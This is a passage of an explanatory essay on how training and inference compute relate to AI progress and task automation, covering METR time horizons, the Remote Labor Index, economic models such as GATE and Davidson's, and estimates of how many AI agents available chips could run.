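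Scaling up reinforcement learning still added little to total compute, because developers started from so little. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase adds 9% to the total. Once the two are equal, which xAI may have reached with Grok 4 in July 2025, a tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. In 2024 and 2025, developers probably scaled reinforcement learning by several orders of magnitude with almost no increase in a run's total compute, while abilities jumped. This accounts for part of the 600-fold gain that total compute doesn't explain.

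It also implies that progress should have slowed once the cheap phase ended. *METR Time Horizons* forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027 for that reason, but this hadn't happened by November 2026. Faisal gives a doubling time of 3.6 months for task length, or tenfold growth a year, the same as in the earlier estimate.

### Benchmarks and paid work

The Remote Labor Index is a closer measure of full automation than METR's software tasks. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients paid for and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Remote Labor Index*, the best agent scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

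The best agent's odds of success rose from 1 to 39 to about 7 to 10, a 27-fold improvement. Another improvement of that size would bring its success rate to 95%, so if the index follows the S-shaped curve common in benchmarks, it is about halfway from its starting point to near-complete success. Compute can't have caused most of the improvement. The compute used in the largest publicly estimated training run only doubled between the two dates, and Astra, the model from the largest such run, scores half as much as Fable 5.2, whose training compute Anthropic hasn't disclosed.

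Unlike most jobs, a freelance project has a brief and ends in something a judge can compare with a professional's version. Agents look less capable on work inside companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often agents finish its researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

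In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared such figures with benchmark-based forecasts at a stricter standard of 80% success. By that measure, agents could handle tasks of about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, while estimates derived from METR's chart were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. The OpenAI figure includes an allowance for ambiguous requests and broken tools, and is lower without it. If task length in real work also grows 3.2- to 4.9-fold per OOM, it would take 2.2 to 3.2 of the 4.7 available OOMs just for real work to reach the task lengths that benchmarks already suggest.

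The METR page gives several reasons for the gap. The human times came from skilled people who were new to the task, and someone who knew the project would be faster. The tasks are mainly software tasks that a program can score. Models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result rather than whether it passed the tests. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* adds that the tasks hardly ever involve working with others, managing scarce resources or facing consequences for mistakes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, METR also found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, was inconsistent on another third, and always failed on the rest, where running it again wouldn't help.

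Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects mainly to the 50% success standard, arguing that nobody would keep an employee who failed at half of the job. METR has responded to this kind of criticism by saying that its 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, though it can't measure a 99% horizon without many more tasks. In November 2026, Hong tested six leading models on Epoch AI's own work tasks in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, including the two models at the top of its general index of AI ability.

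### How much of the progress was compute?

Before the latest jump, researchers had already noticed that AI progress was becoming less closely tied to training compute. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an October 2025 article by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, reported that the best models went from solving about 10% of FrontierMath, a set of problems that take experts hours or days, to solving 25% during the year. It attributed the year's gains largely to better training techniques rather than larger runs. Marcus attributes much of the more recent gains to the software around the model, such as tools for running code and checking results.

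METR has since spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data. It found that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Its best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*.

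The philosopher Toby Ord disputes the size of the effect. As Rodriguez explains, Anthropic's Mythos came from a much bigger training run, and bigger runs tend to bring a one-off jump. After accounting for that jump, progress is only 1.4 times as fast. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, answers that the scores are only the part of the evidence that Anthropic let METR publish. Outsiders can't check the rest. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

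Compute may also contribute through spending on AI that helps with research, since that AI runs on chips too. In October 2026, OpenAI's median researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days, and the heaviest tenth of users used at least $23,000 a day. The FLOP count of a final training run leaves out this compute. Including it would mean that more tenfold increases in compute were behind the gains of 2026, and that each produced less than the training figures suggest.

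## How does more compute translate into a larger share of tasks automated?

Counting abilities gives a poor forecast, partly because nobody agrees on what counts as one. Economic models of automation use a smaller unit, the task. They assume that AI can do a task once its compute passes some threshold, which differs from task to task. The share of tasks AI can do therefore follows a curve that climbs towards 100% as compute grows. Half of past scaling would increase compute by 4.7 OOMs. How much work this automates depends on the curve's shape, which modellers mostly have to assume.

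### Is there a hardest task?

Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* breaks jobs down into "atomistic tasks." Teaching economics, for example, involves recalling theories, planning a lecture, preparing slides, speaking, and reading students' faces. Each task is a kind of computation, and some take machines far more of it than others. Adding two numbers takes one FLOP, while walking over uneven ground takes a great many, though it feels effortless to people.

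Dividing work into small units also helps answer the objection that automation can never be complete because technology keeps creating new tasks. Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs mostly recombine old atomistic tasks. For example, writing prompts for a chatbot was a new job, but it consists of defining a goal, writing, reading the result and judging it, which people did before chatbots existed.

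In their model, machines can do every task up to some level of difficulty, I, which grows exponentially. If there is a hardest task, with difficulty I_max, then

share automated = log I ÷ log I_max

Each OOM of compute adds the same number of percentage points to the share of tasks automated, which reaches 100% when I reaches I_max. A hardest task should exist, because people do all of these tasks with brains of finite computing capacity.

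If there is no hardest task, Korinek and Suh use a Pareto distribution, which has an endless tail of ever rarer and harder tasks:

share automated = 1 − I^(−λ)

Each OOM then automates the same fraction of the remaining tasks, so full automation never arrives, though the share left can become too small to matter much. That fraction depends on λ, which sets how thin the tail is. If λ is 0.01, 4.7 OOMs still leave 90% of the remaining tasks to people. If λ is 0.3, each OOM halves the remaining tasks, and 4.7 OOMs leave 4% of them.

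Korinek and Suh state their several simulated scenarios in years. The table gives three of them in OOMs, assuming that I grows as fast as training compute has, 4.7-fold a year. At that rate, half of past scaling takes seven years.

| Scenario | Assumed pace | OOMs to full automation | Share automated after 4.7 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual (endless tail) | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | never | 63% |
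| Baseline AGI (hardest task exists) | all tasks within 20 years | 13.4 | 75% |
| Aggressive AGI (hardest task exists) | all tasks within 5 years | 3.4 | 100% |

All three scenarios start with 61% of tasks automated, which includes everything that machines of any kind already do. Korinek and Suh chose that figure so that workers in the model receive 66% of income, roughly their actual share. The 5 and 20 years come from a 2023 guess by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, about when AGI would arrive. The table therefore shows what such guesses imply and is not evidence for any of them.

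Wages also depend on the distribution. Automation makes workers more productive in the tasks that remain, but it crowds them into fewer tasks. If the distribution has an endless tail, then with the paper's parameter values, wages keep rising in the long run as long as machines take over less than about 18% of the remaining tasks each year, because investment in capital can keep up. If there is a hardest task, wages collapse before machines can do everything, after about three years in the aggressive scenario.

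A fourth scenario mixes the two distributions. AI automates a large share of tasks within a few years, leaving a long tail that it can't automate. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year. The tail might consist of tasks that are hard to compute, or of work that society reserves for people, such as judging court cases. No amount of training compute would shorten the second kind of tail. During the first few years, it would be hard to tell this scenario from one that ends in full automation.

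### Davidson's two points

Davidson fixes the curve with two points. AI trained with 10^32 effective FLOP can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, and AI trained with 10^36 can perform all of them. Both figures assume 2020 algorithms, and the 10^36 figure is the median from the biological anchors. Davidson chose 20% for the first point because a few isolated successes, such as self-driving cars, could account for 5%, while AI that did 50% would already be close to transforming the economy. Automating 20% of the work would be worth about $10 trillion a year, since world output is about $100 trillion and workers receive roughly half of it.

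Several weak pieces of evidence support a gap of four orders of magnitude (OOMs) of compute between automating 20% and 100% of tasks. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed, from an impression of what each could do, that AI might need two more improvements of that size to get from 20% to 100%, which implies a gap of about five OOMs. Extrapolated test scores also suggest that language models will solve some benchmarks about four OOMs before others, and real jobs vary more than benchmarks do.

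Data on human brain size suggests a smaller gap. Among people, a 10% larger brain is associated with about five more IQ points. If this relationship is extrapolated very far, a brain ten times larger gains about 120 points, which seems enough to go from doing a fifth of cognitive work to doing all of it. A model ten times larger might need 100 times more training compute, so the gap would be two orders of magnitude. But AI's abilities are much more uneven than a person's. A model that is weak overall can still be excellent at a few tasks and automate those early, which widens the gap.

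Unlike the evidence from brains, Cotra's training horizons suggest a wide gap between the compute needed to automate 20% of tasks and the compute needed to automate all of them. If examples lasting ten seconds are enough to learn 20% of tasks but the rest require examples lasting a month, the gap is more than five orders of magnitude. However, automating part of a job can be so awkward that firms wait until AI can do nearly all of it, which narrows the gap.

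The AI of 2023 sets an upper limit on the gap. Davidson judged that 300 times the largest run of the time, or about 10^27 effective FLOP, would not be enough for 20% of tasks, so the gap between the requirement for 20% and 10^36 is less than nine OOMs. (Davidson's summary also derives a limit of 7.5 OOMs from the largest run itself, at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, but the distance from there to 10^36 is 11.5.) These hints show how ability changes with size or compute, not what share of tasks AI can do. The link to jobs rests on Davidson's judgement.

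If algorithms have improved threefold a year, the threshold for half of past scaling, 4.6 × 10^31 FLOP, is equivalent to about 3 × 10^34 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. On a straight line between Davidson's two points, AI trained with that much compute could do about 70% of cognitive tasks. If the gap between the points is eight OOMs and full automation still takes 10^36 FLOP, the share is 85%. If the gap is one OOM, the share is below 20%, because most of the automation happens in the last tenfold increase in compute. A wider gap therefore brings partial automation sooner without changing when the last task is automated.

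### From the gap to a date

Davidson mainly wanted to know how long AI would take to cross the gap. The effective compute in the largest training run is the product of software quality, FLOP per dollar and dollars spent, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs. With human investment alone, Davidson's simple model gives about 0.5 OOMs a year, or eight years for four OOMs. A more detailed version with more bottlenecks gives 12 years.

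AI shortens this time by helping with the research. If AI automates a share x of tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which raises output by a factor of at least 1 ÷ (1 − x). If AI does unlimited amounts of the automated tasks, Davidson's best guess is that bottlenecks limit the increase to 1 ÷ (1 − x)^3. Automating half the tasks therefore raises output between 2-fold and 8-fold, and automating 20% raises it between 1.25-fold and 2-fold. The same formula applies to research on chips and algorithms, so each automated task helps automate the next one sooner. This cuts Davidson's 12 years to five. When Davidson ran the model many times with inputs drawn from plausible ranges, the median was 2.9 years, with 10% of runs below 0.8 years and 10% above 12.5.

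The feedback makes the model respond oddly to harder tasks. In the model, investment in AI takes off when AI can automate 6% of tasks. If you raise the compute requirement for automating 100% of tasks but leave the requirement for 20% unchanged, investment takes off earlier, because the curve gets flatter and reaches 6% at a lower level of compute.

The dates also depend on the share of tasks that AI can already do. John Crox's 2025 update, which put full automation in 2030, derived its lower compute requirement by extrapolating from the AI of late 2024. Crox assumed that the best models then had about 10^27 effective FLOP, counted with 2022 algorithms, and that going from 1% to 100% of AI research tasks takes six orders of magnitude more compute. If those models could do 2.5% of the tasks, full automation is a little over five orders of magnitude away, at 2 × 10^32 FLOP. If they could do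 1% and the full range takes eight orders of magnitude, the requirement is 10^35 FLOP.

If algorithms have since improved threefold a year, those two requirements become about 2 × 10^30 and 10^33 FLOP with 2026 algorithms. Half of past scaling would reach 4.6 × 10^31 FLOP, which is between the two. The answer therefore depends on whether the AI of 2024 could do 1% or 2.5% of research tasks and on how long the tail is, and nobody has measured either well enough to settle the question.

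Later models have focused on AI research, which is purely cognitive and so avoids the question of robots. The AI Futures Model, one of the most detailed, has 33 parameters and is extremely sensitive to METR's time horizons. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight parameters and reaches that date by continuing existing trends in compute and automation. Its assumptions are easier to see, but it still needs a curve relating compute to automation. The forecast also covers only AI research, and an AI that can do nearly all of that work may still be far from able to do everyone's job.

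### GATE's straight line

*GATE* uses a similar curve to Davidson's for the whole economy, physical work included. Its automation equation is

share automated = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C − log S) ÷ (log T − log S)

C is the effective compute behind the best AI system. Machines can already do a share f₀ of tasks. That share starts to rise when C reaches S, and it reaches 100% when C reaches T. Between S and T, each OOM of C adds the same number of percentage points, as in Korinek and Suh's version with a hardest task.

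The default values, with the reasons that the *GATE* paper gives for them, are:

- T is 10^36.5 effective FLOP, with a range from 10^33 to 10^41. This is a rough central figure from Cotra's biological anchors.
- f₀ is 10%. Spending on computers had reached about 0.1% of world output by the 2000s, which in the model implies that machines could do about 10% of tasks. A study of American automation between 1987 and 2017 found a change of similar size.
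- S lies 55% of the way back from T towards the largest run at the start of 2025, 5 × 10^25 FLOP. That puts S at about 10^30.6. The paper reasons that a decade of growth on current trends would add about five OOMs, and that AI might by then be ready to automate a substantial share of work.

T comes from the same source as Davidson's 10^36, and S is a guess about what AI will be able to do in the mid-2030s, so neither is a measurement. With the default values, five OOMs (about half of past scaling) bring the largest run only to the point where automation begins to spread.

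Inference compute moves that point closer. *GATE* assumes a system can use up to 10^5 times the minimum inference compute on a hard task, and it counts every two OOMs of inference as one OOM of training. C can therefore be up to 2.5 OOMs larger than the training run. The table applies the equation to a training run of 4.6 × 10^31 FLOP, ignoring the small algorithmic gains since the start of 2025.

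| Compute for full automation, T | Where automation starts to spread, S | Share automated, training alone | Share automated, with maximum inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 10^29.0 | 70% | 100% |
| 10^36.5 (default) | 10^30.6 | 27% | 65% |
| 10^41 | 10^32.6 | 10% | 27% |

Half of past scaling automates all tasks in the first row but only about a quarter in the last, even with maximum inference. With the default T, training compute would have to grow by another 2.3 orders of magnitude to automate all tasks.

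The default curve seems to underestimate automation at its low end. Astra's 10^27 FLOP, multiplied by threefold annual gains in algorithms since the start of 2025 and by the maximum inference boost, comes to about 10^30.3, just short of S. The equation therefore implies that AI in late 2026 can do no more of the world's work than machines could in early 2025. This is hard to reconcile with the jump in agents' scores on the Remote Labor Index, though that index covers freelance computer projects, which are a small part of all work and favourable to AI. S is probably too high, and T may be too.

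### Most tasks within two decades

Epoch AI's announcement of *GATE* reports that the world economy can assemble enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades, even if research on chips and software yields modest returns. On the default curve, AI reaches 50% of tasks when C is 10^33.2. With the maximum inference boost, that takes a training run of 10^30.7 effective FLOP, five OOMs above the largest run at the start of 2025. Growing by five OOMs over 20 years means growing by 0.25 OOMs a year. If physical compute has recently grown fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute has grown by about 1.2 OOMs a year, nearly five times that rate.

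Even the highest T in the range, 10^41, hardly changes the conclusion. AI would then need about eight OOMs to reach half of all tasks, or 0.4 OOMs a year. The result depends much less on the value of T than on the assumption that T exists. *GATE* assumes that enough compute can automate every task and that physical work needs no robots. If Korinek and Suh's endless tail is the better description, or if some tasks need something other than compute, the economy could assemble all this compute and still never automate everything. The *GATE* paper notes that the equation can accommodate other curves, so a modeller could include the endless tail. The published result estimates how fast the economy can supply compute, given enormous investment, but assumes how much compute automation requires.

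Epoch AI says in its documentation for the model that the outputs are conditional on the assumptions and are not its own forecasts. The numbers are much less reliable than the general patterns. Some results may be errors by the program that searches for the best investment plan, so Epoch AI suggests changing the settings slightly to see whether a surprising result persists.

### Investors who doubt full automation

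An optional part of *GATE* models investors' uncertainty about whether AI can automate every task. Investors assign probabilities to several possible automation curves. All of these match the true curve at first, but some flatten at a ceiling. As AI improves, investors rule out any ceiling it passes.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, give 50% odds that automation stops at 30% of tasks and 50% odds that it reaches 100%. On the default curve, AI passes 30% at about 10^31.9 effective FLOP. The two curves are identical up to 30%, so investors can't tell which is right until AI passes that point, when they learn that full automation is possible. In the real world, too, steady progress up to 30% would be poor evidence about whether AI can automate the remaining 70%.

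Investment stays high even when full automation is uncertain. In the default simulation, the economy initially invests 24% of world output in AI. If there is only a 50% chance of automating all work, and developers also ignore most of the benefits their research brings to others, the share is still about 15%. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so even a 50% chance of automating all their work justifies a very large investment.

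In this add-on, the investors' doubts are always mistaken, because the model is meant to study the transition to AGI and its true curve must therefore reach 100%. The 15% describes what cautious investors do in a world where full automation is coming, not in one where AI stops at 30%.

Potlogea and Ho also turned on a third brake, which stops people from moving to other tasks when AI takes over theirs. With all three brakes on, the model economy still grows 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, about as fast as East Asian economies grew at their peak. In the default simulation, growth may exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho consider the default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely.

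### $25 trillion that nobody invested

The model fails most clearly on investment. According to Potlogea and Ho, the best plan for 2025 would have put $25 trillion into AI. The *GATE* paper estimates that the major AI firms spent about $200 billion in 2024, less than a hundredth as much.

Potlogea and Ho list possible explanations for the mismatch. AI firms may capture only a small part of the benefits, though allowing for this alone barely changes the model's initial investment. Investors may expect governments to block AI or tax its profits. Robots for physical work may cost more than the model assumes. Investors may also copy each other or assume that the world will stay as it is. Finally, the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see. Potlogea and Ho can't identify the main cause, but they take the mismatch as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

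The hundredfold gap between the investment *GATE* predicts and actual investment is at least as much evidence against the model as evidence that investors were slow to react. Ordinary caution can't explain a gap that large, since the add-on that assumes 50% odds of a ceiling removes only part of it. Either investors think full automation is much less likely, or much further off, than *GATE* assumes, or money can't be turned into AI progress nearly as fast as it assumes. Investment has grown a great deal since 2025, which fits the view that investors were slow to react, but it is still far below a quarter of world output.

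In a review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub praised the model's treatment of compute, especially the distinction between better software, which improves every chip already installed, and better hardware, which helps only new purchases. His main criticism was that the model uses a single fixed number for how well AI's work can substitute for people's. AI may begin by helping experienced workers and end by supervising them, which would change the relationship just when the model relies on it most. Golub also wanted more about new tasks, such as taking part in trials of drugs that AI has designed. Korinek and Suh's recombination argument answers this only partly, because a trial volunteer contributes a human body, which more compute can't replace.

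*GATE* has no competing firms because a single imaginary planner makes every investment decision. Golub suggested adding taxes and subsidies to study what governments could do. Greenblatt spent about three hours on the other published review and skipped parts of the paper. He thought *GATE* was better than earlier models at describing how income from automation pays for more chip factories.

Some AI researchers instead object that *GATE* is too cautious. It leaves out technological progress outside AI, and it doesn't let AI improve its own software by several orders of magnitude in a year unless the whole economy grows at absurd rates. Neither objection is about how much compute full automation needs, but both suggest it could happen sooner.

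### How wide could the gap be?

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu consider whether tasks differ so much in difficulty that automation could take generations. They name general-purpose robotics as the most plausible reason. The largest compute gap between AI's first noticeable effects on the economy and full automation that they find proposed in a detailed study is about ten orders of magnitude. They expect AI to cross even that gap within 30 to 40 years at the slowest, because spending, chips and software all contribute.

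Half of past scaling would cover slightly less than half of a gap of ten orders of magnitude, but ten is not a firm upper limit. Erdil and Besiroglu cite Cotra and Davidson, who both use the biological anchors and assume that some finite amount of compute is enough for full automation. If no finite amount is enough, the gap has no finite size.

Erdil and Besiroglu also argue that automating the last tasks adds the most value, because tasks depend on each other and the ones people still do hold back the rest. If f is the share of tasks that AI can't do, and AI does unlimited amounts of everything else, output rises by a factor of f^((1 − ρ)/ρ), where ρ is a negative number that measures how badly the remaining tasks hold back the others. If ρ is −1, the factor is 1 ÷ f². Automating half of all tasks then multiplies output by 4, and automating the next 40% multiplies it by another 25. Steady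 growth in the share of tasks automated can therefore produce a very uneven rise in output, with most of the gain near the end. That gives developers a growing reason to automate the remaining tasks, provided they have enough chips to run the AI.

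## How much compute would it take to run AI workers in place of people?

Full automation requires running enough copies of a trained model to do everyone's work at the same time. The forum post *Counting AGIs* describes two extremes. If the first human-level systems are expensive to run, only a few copies can work at once and the world hardly changes. If they are cheap to run, the post predicts hundreds of millions of copies and a sudden transformation.

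### A brain's worth of chips for everyone

The simplest estimate of the workforce's compute comes from Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*. He argues that AI will at first need at least as much inference compute to do remote work as people's brains use to do it. He therefore expects AI's work to overtake people's in economic importance when AI's total inference compute passes that of all human brains. With Carlsmith's figure for one brain and a population of about eight billion, that total is

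10^15 FLOP/s × 8 × 10^9 = 8 × 10^24 FLOP/s, or about 10^25.

At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips supplied about 4 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which was 2,000 times (3.3 orders of magnitude) less than it would take to run AI workers in place of people.

Erdil expects the gap to close in about 20 years. If chips keep getting cheaper at the current rate, a dollar will by then buy 3 × 10^20 FLOP, and spending $10 trillion a year would buy 10^26 FLOP/s, about ten times what all human brains supply. Erdil calls this an enormous investment, and it is a hundred times what the world spent on Nvidia's chips in 2024.

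The 2,000-fold figure overstates the gap for work because it counts all eight billion people, including children and pensioners. People also work only about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, while a chip can run nonstop. The blogger Milkweed estimates in *Compute as People* that there are roughly one billion knowledge workers. About 240 million AI copies running nonstop would cover their hours, and at 10^15 FLOP/s each they would need 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP/s.

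The stock of chips has also grown. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that it was equivalent to about 20 million H100s in May 2026, or 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s. Running AI workers for all knowledge work would then take about 12 times that much compute, and replacing all 3.6 billion workers would take about 43 times as much. Both figures assume that no chips are used for training or anything else.

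The estimate of the brain's compute is less certain than any of these adjustments. Carlsmith's mechanistic estimates range from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. At the low end, the chips that existed in May 2026 could do all the world's work, and at the high end they would fall short by a factor of more than 4,000.

### The price of one worker

In 2023, *Explosive growth from AI automation* used the brain figure to estimate the cost of running an AI worker. Erdil and Besiroglu considered an H100, a chip that costs about $30,000 and performs about 4 × 10^15 operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise than the arithmetic behind the usual 10^15 FLOP/s figure. They assumed the chip runs at 40% of its peak for three years and uses another $30,000 of energy, which gives about 2 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar. A brain performs about 3 × 10^22 FLOP a year, so one human-equivalent worker costs about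 $15,000 a year.

Erdil and Besiroglu mistakenly treat the $15,000 as the price of building a worker. Their figure of 2 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar already counts the computation a chip does over three years, so $15,000 is closer to the cost of one year of the worker's operation. On the same assumptions, buying the worker takes about 0.6 of an H100, or $19,000 of hardware, and three years of energy costs about as much again, for a total of $37,000. Their growth model predicts that the economy would grow by more than 30% a year if it saved 20% of its income and a worker cost $15,000. At $37,000, it would have to save nearly 40% to grow as fast, which some East Asian countries have done.

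If a brain needs 10^16 FLOP/s instead, the cost rises tenfold, and Erdil and Besiroglu think growth this fast would be unlikely at 2023 prices. But they point out that the price of compute halves about every 2.5 years. They also leave out robots, such as industrial welding robots, which cost around $100,000 each. They estimated that all the computing hardware in the world could run at most 100 million simulated workers, under 3% of the human workforce.

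Most tasks should need much less compute than a whole brain, so *GATE* gives each task its own runtime compute requirement, from 10^15 FLOP a year for the easiest to 10^24 for the hardest. The low end is based on reading printed characters, one of the first tasks that machines took over. An early network used about a million FLOP per character, so reading 20 characters a second for a year takes about 6 × 10^14 FLOP. The high end is Carlsmith's brain figure, which the model raises by 1.5 OOMs because brains are very efficient. In between, the requirement rises by the same factor with each step in difficulty.

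The table shows the compute this implies if the world's 3.6 billion workers are spread evenly over the tasks and AI has to match their current hours. It assumes H100s running at their peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s and 2025 algorithms.

| Tasks that AI takes over | H100s per worker on the hardest of them | H100s to do all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest 50% | 0.001 | 170,000 |
| Easiest 70% | 0.06 | 11 million |
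| Easiest 80% | 0.5 | 87 million |
| Easiest 90% | 4 | 690 million |
| All | 32 | 5.5 billion |

The hardest tenth of tasks takes 87% of the chips. On these numbers, the 20 million H100-equivalents of May 2026 could run the easiest 73% of the world's work, if AI were able to do it. Running all of it would take about 275 times as many chips.

The total depends heavily on how much compute the hardest task needs. *GATE* allows that estimate to be off by two orders of magnitude in either direction, so the number of H100s needed for all tasks ranges from about 70 million to 450 billion. *GATE* also assumes that compute requirements rise evenly from the easiest task to the hardest. There is evidence only for the two ends, and the estimate for the hardest task relies on the same brain estimate that Erdil uses.

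### Spending more on training to spend less on running

*GATE* assumes an exchange rate of about two OOMs of inference compute for one OOM of training compute, up to a limit. Villalobos and Atkinson, whose 2023 estimates the model uses, found that most single techniques can shift only one or two OOMs between training and inference, and that combining them rarely shifts more than a few.

Under this assumption, an AI can do a task that needs a larger model than anyone has trained, but it has to use more inference compute. Suppose a task needs a training run of 10^32 FLOP and the largest run so far used 10^31. The AI then needs 100 times the normal inference compute, so a worker that would normally take one H100 takes 100. With a shortfall of 2.5 OOMs, the most that *GATE* allows, each worker takes 100,000 H100s, or about $3 billion of chips.

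Whether the larger training run saves compute overall depends on how many AI workers the developer wants. In this example, the smaller run uses 9 × 10^31 fewer FLOP for training but needs about 3 × 10^24 more FLOP for each year of one worker's output, so the saving is gone after about 30 million worker-years. A developer who wants a few thousand AI researchers should train the smaller model and use more compute to run it, while one who wants to replace a large part of the workforce should train the larger model.

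This also affects the claim that, under *GATE*'s default settings, half of past scaling could automate 65% of tasks with maximum inference but only 27% without it. The hardest of those extra tasks would take more than 2,000 H100s per worker, or about $67 million of chips, so few employers would pay for AI to do them even though it could.

Developers can also make the opposite trade, within about one order of magnitude, by training a model on more compute than its tasks require so that it needs less compute to run. This makes sense if they expect to run a great many copies.

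Training AI workers and running them compete for the same chips. Reaching the threshold for half of past scaling, 4.6 × 10^31 FLOP, would take about 13 billion H100s running for 100 days at 40% of peak speed. At the same 40%, those chips could afterwards run about five billion copies, each using as much compute as one brain. That is more copies than there are workers in the world. The chips would also nearly cover the last row of the table, which requires about 14 billion H100s at 40% of peak.

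If full automation takes a training run that large, the world would have enough chips to run AI workers in place of people almost at once. With a much smaller training run, people would keep most of their jobs for years after AI became able to do them, because there would be too few chips to replace them. For example, the lowest estimate from the Direct Approach, 1.7 × 10^29 FLOP, takes about 50 million H100s for 100 days, and these could run only about 20 million brain-sized workers.

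### How many agents could the chips of 2027 run?

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, avoid the brain altogether. They count the sessions that a chip can hold, where an agent is one continuously running session of a model like those behind the coding tools Claude Code and Codex. Their estimate has three steps:

1. They take projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027. This is the fast memory that sits next to an AI chip, and its supply limits how many chips manufacturers can make. The shipments give a number of chips, counted in units of Nvidia's GB300.
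2. They multiply the number of chips by the number of agents that one GB300 can run at once.
3. They convert agents into full-time employees by hours. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, as much as 4.2 people.

With the most capable models, the chips could run about 33 million to 167 million agents, which would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. For comparison, the United States has roughly 100 million knowledge workers. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same chips could run 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours as eight billion employees. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes nearly two billion agents as the upper bound.

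The figure for the cheaper model rests on tests of how many agents a chip can serve. In AgentPerf, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, simulated agents work through recorded coding sessions that involve reasoning, calling tools and editing code. The test adds agents until the system can no longer keep them all running at a set speed. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, Artificial Analysis sets three speeds, 20, 60 and 180 tokens a second, so the count depends on the speed required. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 57.5 agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200, an older chip.

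Li and Bye's estimate nearly agrees with Erdil's, although it looks far more optimistic. If the 1.9 billion agents were calculated at 57.5 per chip, the estimate assumes about 33 million GB300s. Each is roughly 2.5 times as fast as an H100, which makes about 8 × 10^22 FLOP/s in total, or 80 million brains. Working nonstop, 80 million copies would cover the hours of about 350 million employees, which is near the middle of Li and Bye's range for the best models. The agreement may be partly luck, since the two methods have little in common. The estimates seem to conflict mostly because Erdil compares the chips of 2024 with every brain on Earth, while Li and Bye compare about 20 times as many chips with American office workers and let the agents work at night.

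FLOP/s is a poor measure of how many agents a chip can run, because chips often run out of memory before they run out of computing power. An agent rereads its whole history at every step, and chips keep that history in memory to avoid recomputing it. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, more than 85% of the tokens that agents use come from such stored text, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*.

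*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposes an index that also accounts for memory and the links between chips. On this index a GB300 is worth eight H200s, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian trade-press report. The two AgentPerf figures imply that it is worth 41. The index leaves out how well the software suits the chip, and when Epoch AI checked it on a real model, Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered only about half the predicted output. Estimates of this kind can easily be off by a factor of several.

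Li and Bye also assume in their totals that all the new chips run agents. Their revenue estimate uses a more cautious assumption, that 20% of the compute serves paying customers. Twenty percent of the AI workforce would equal 28 million to 140 million employees, or 1% to 4% of the world's workers. At October 2026 prices, those customers would pay $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if it kept growing fivefold a year. Li and Bye conclude that the industry could end up with more agents than customers want to hire. Delays in building data centres could also leave many of the chips idle.

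An hour of an agent's work also differs from an hour of a person's. Agents often work faster, but the quality of their work varies, and the leading models still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own employees in November 2026. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) made an earlier estimate by comparing the tokens that OpenAI's models process each day with the tokens' worth of reading, thinking and writing that a person does. It gives 7 million workers in one passage and tens of millions in another, both only for the narrow set of tasks that AI could do.

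Nobody has a good figure for how much compute a unit of finished work takes. The forum post *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* uses a similar approach to estimate electricity demand. It concludes that inference could become a serious bottleneck if the number of tokens per unit of useful work is high, and that this number is poorly measured.

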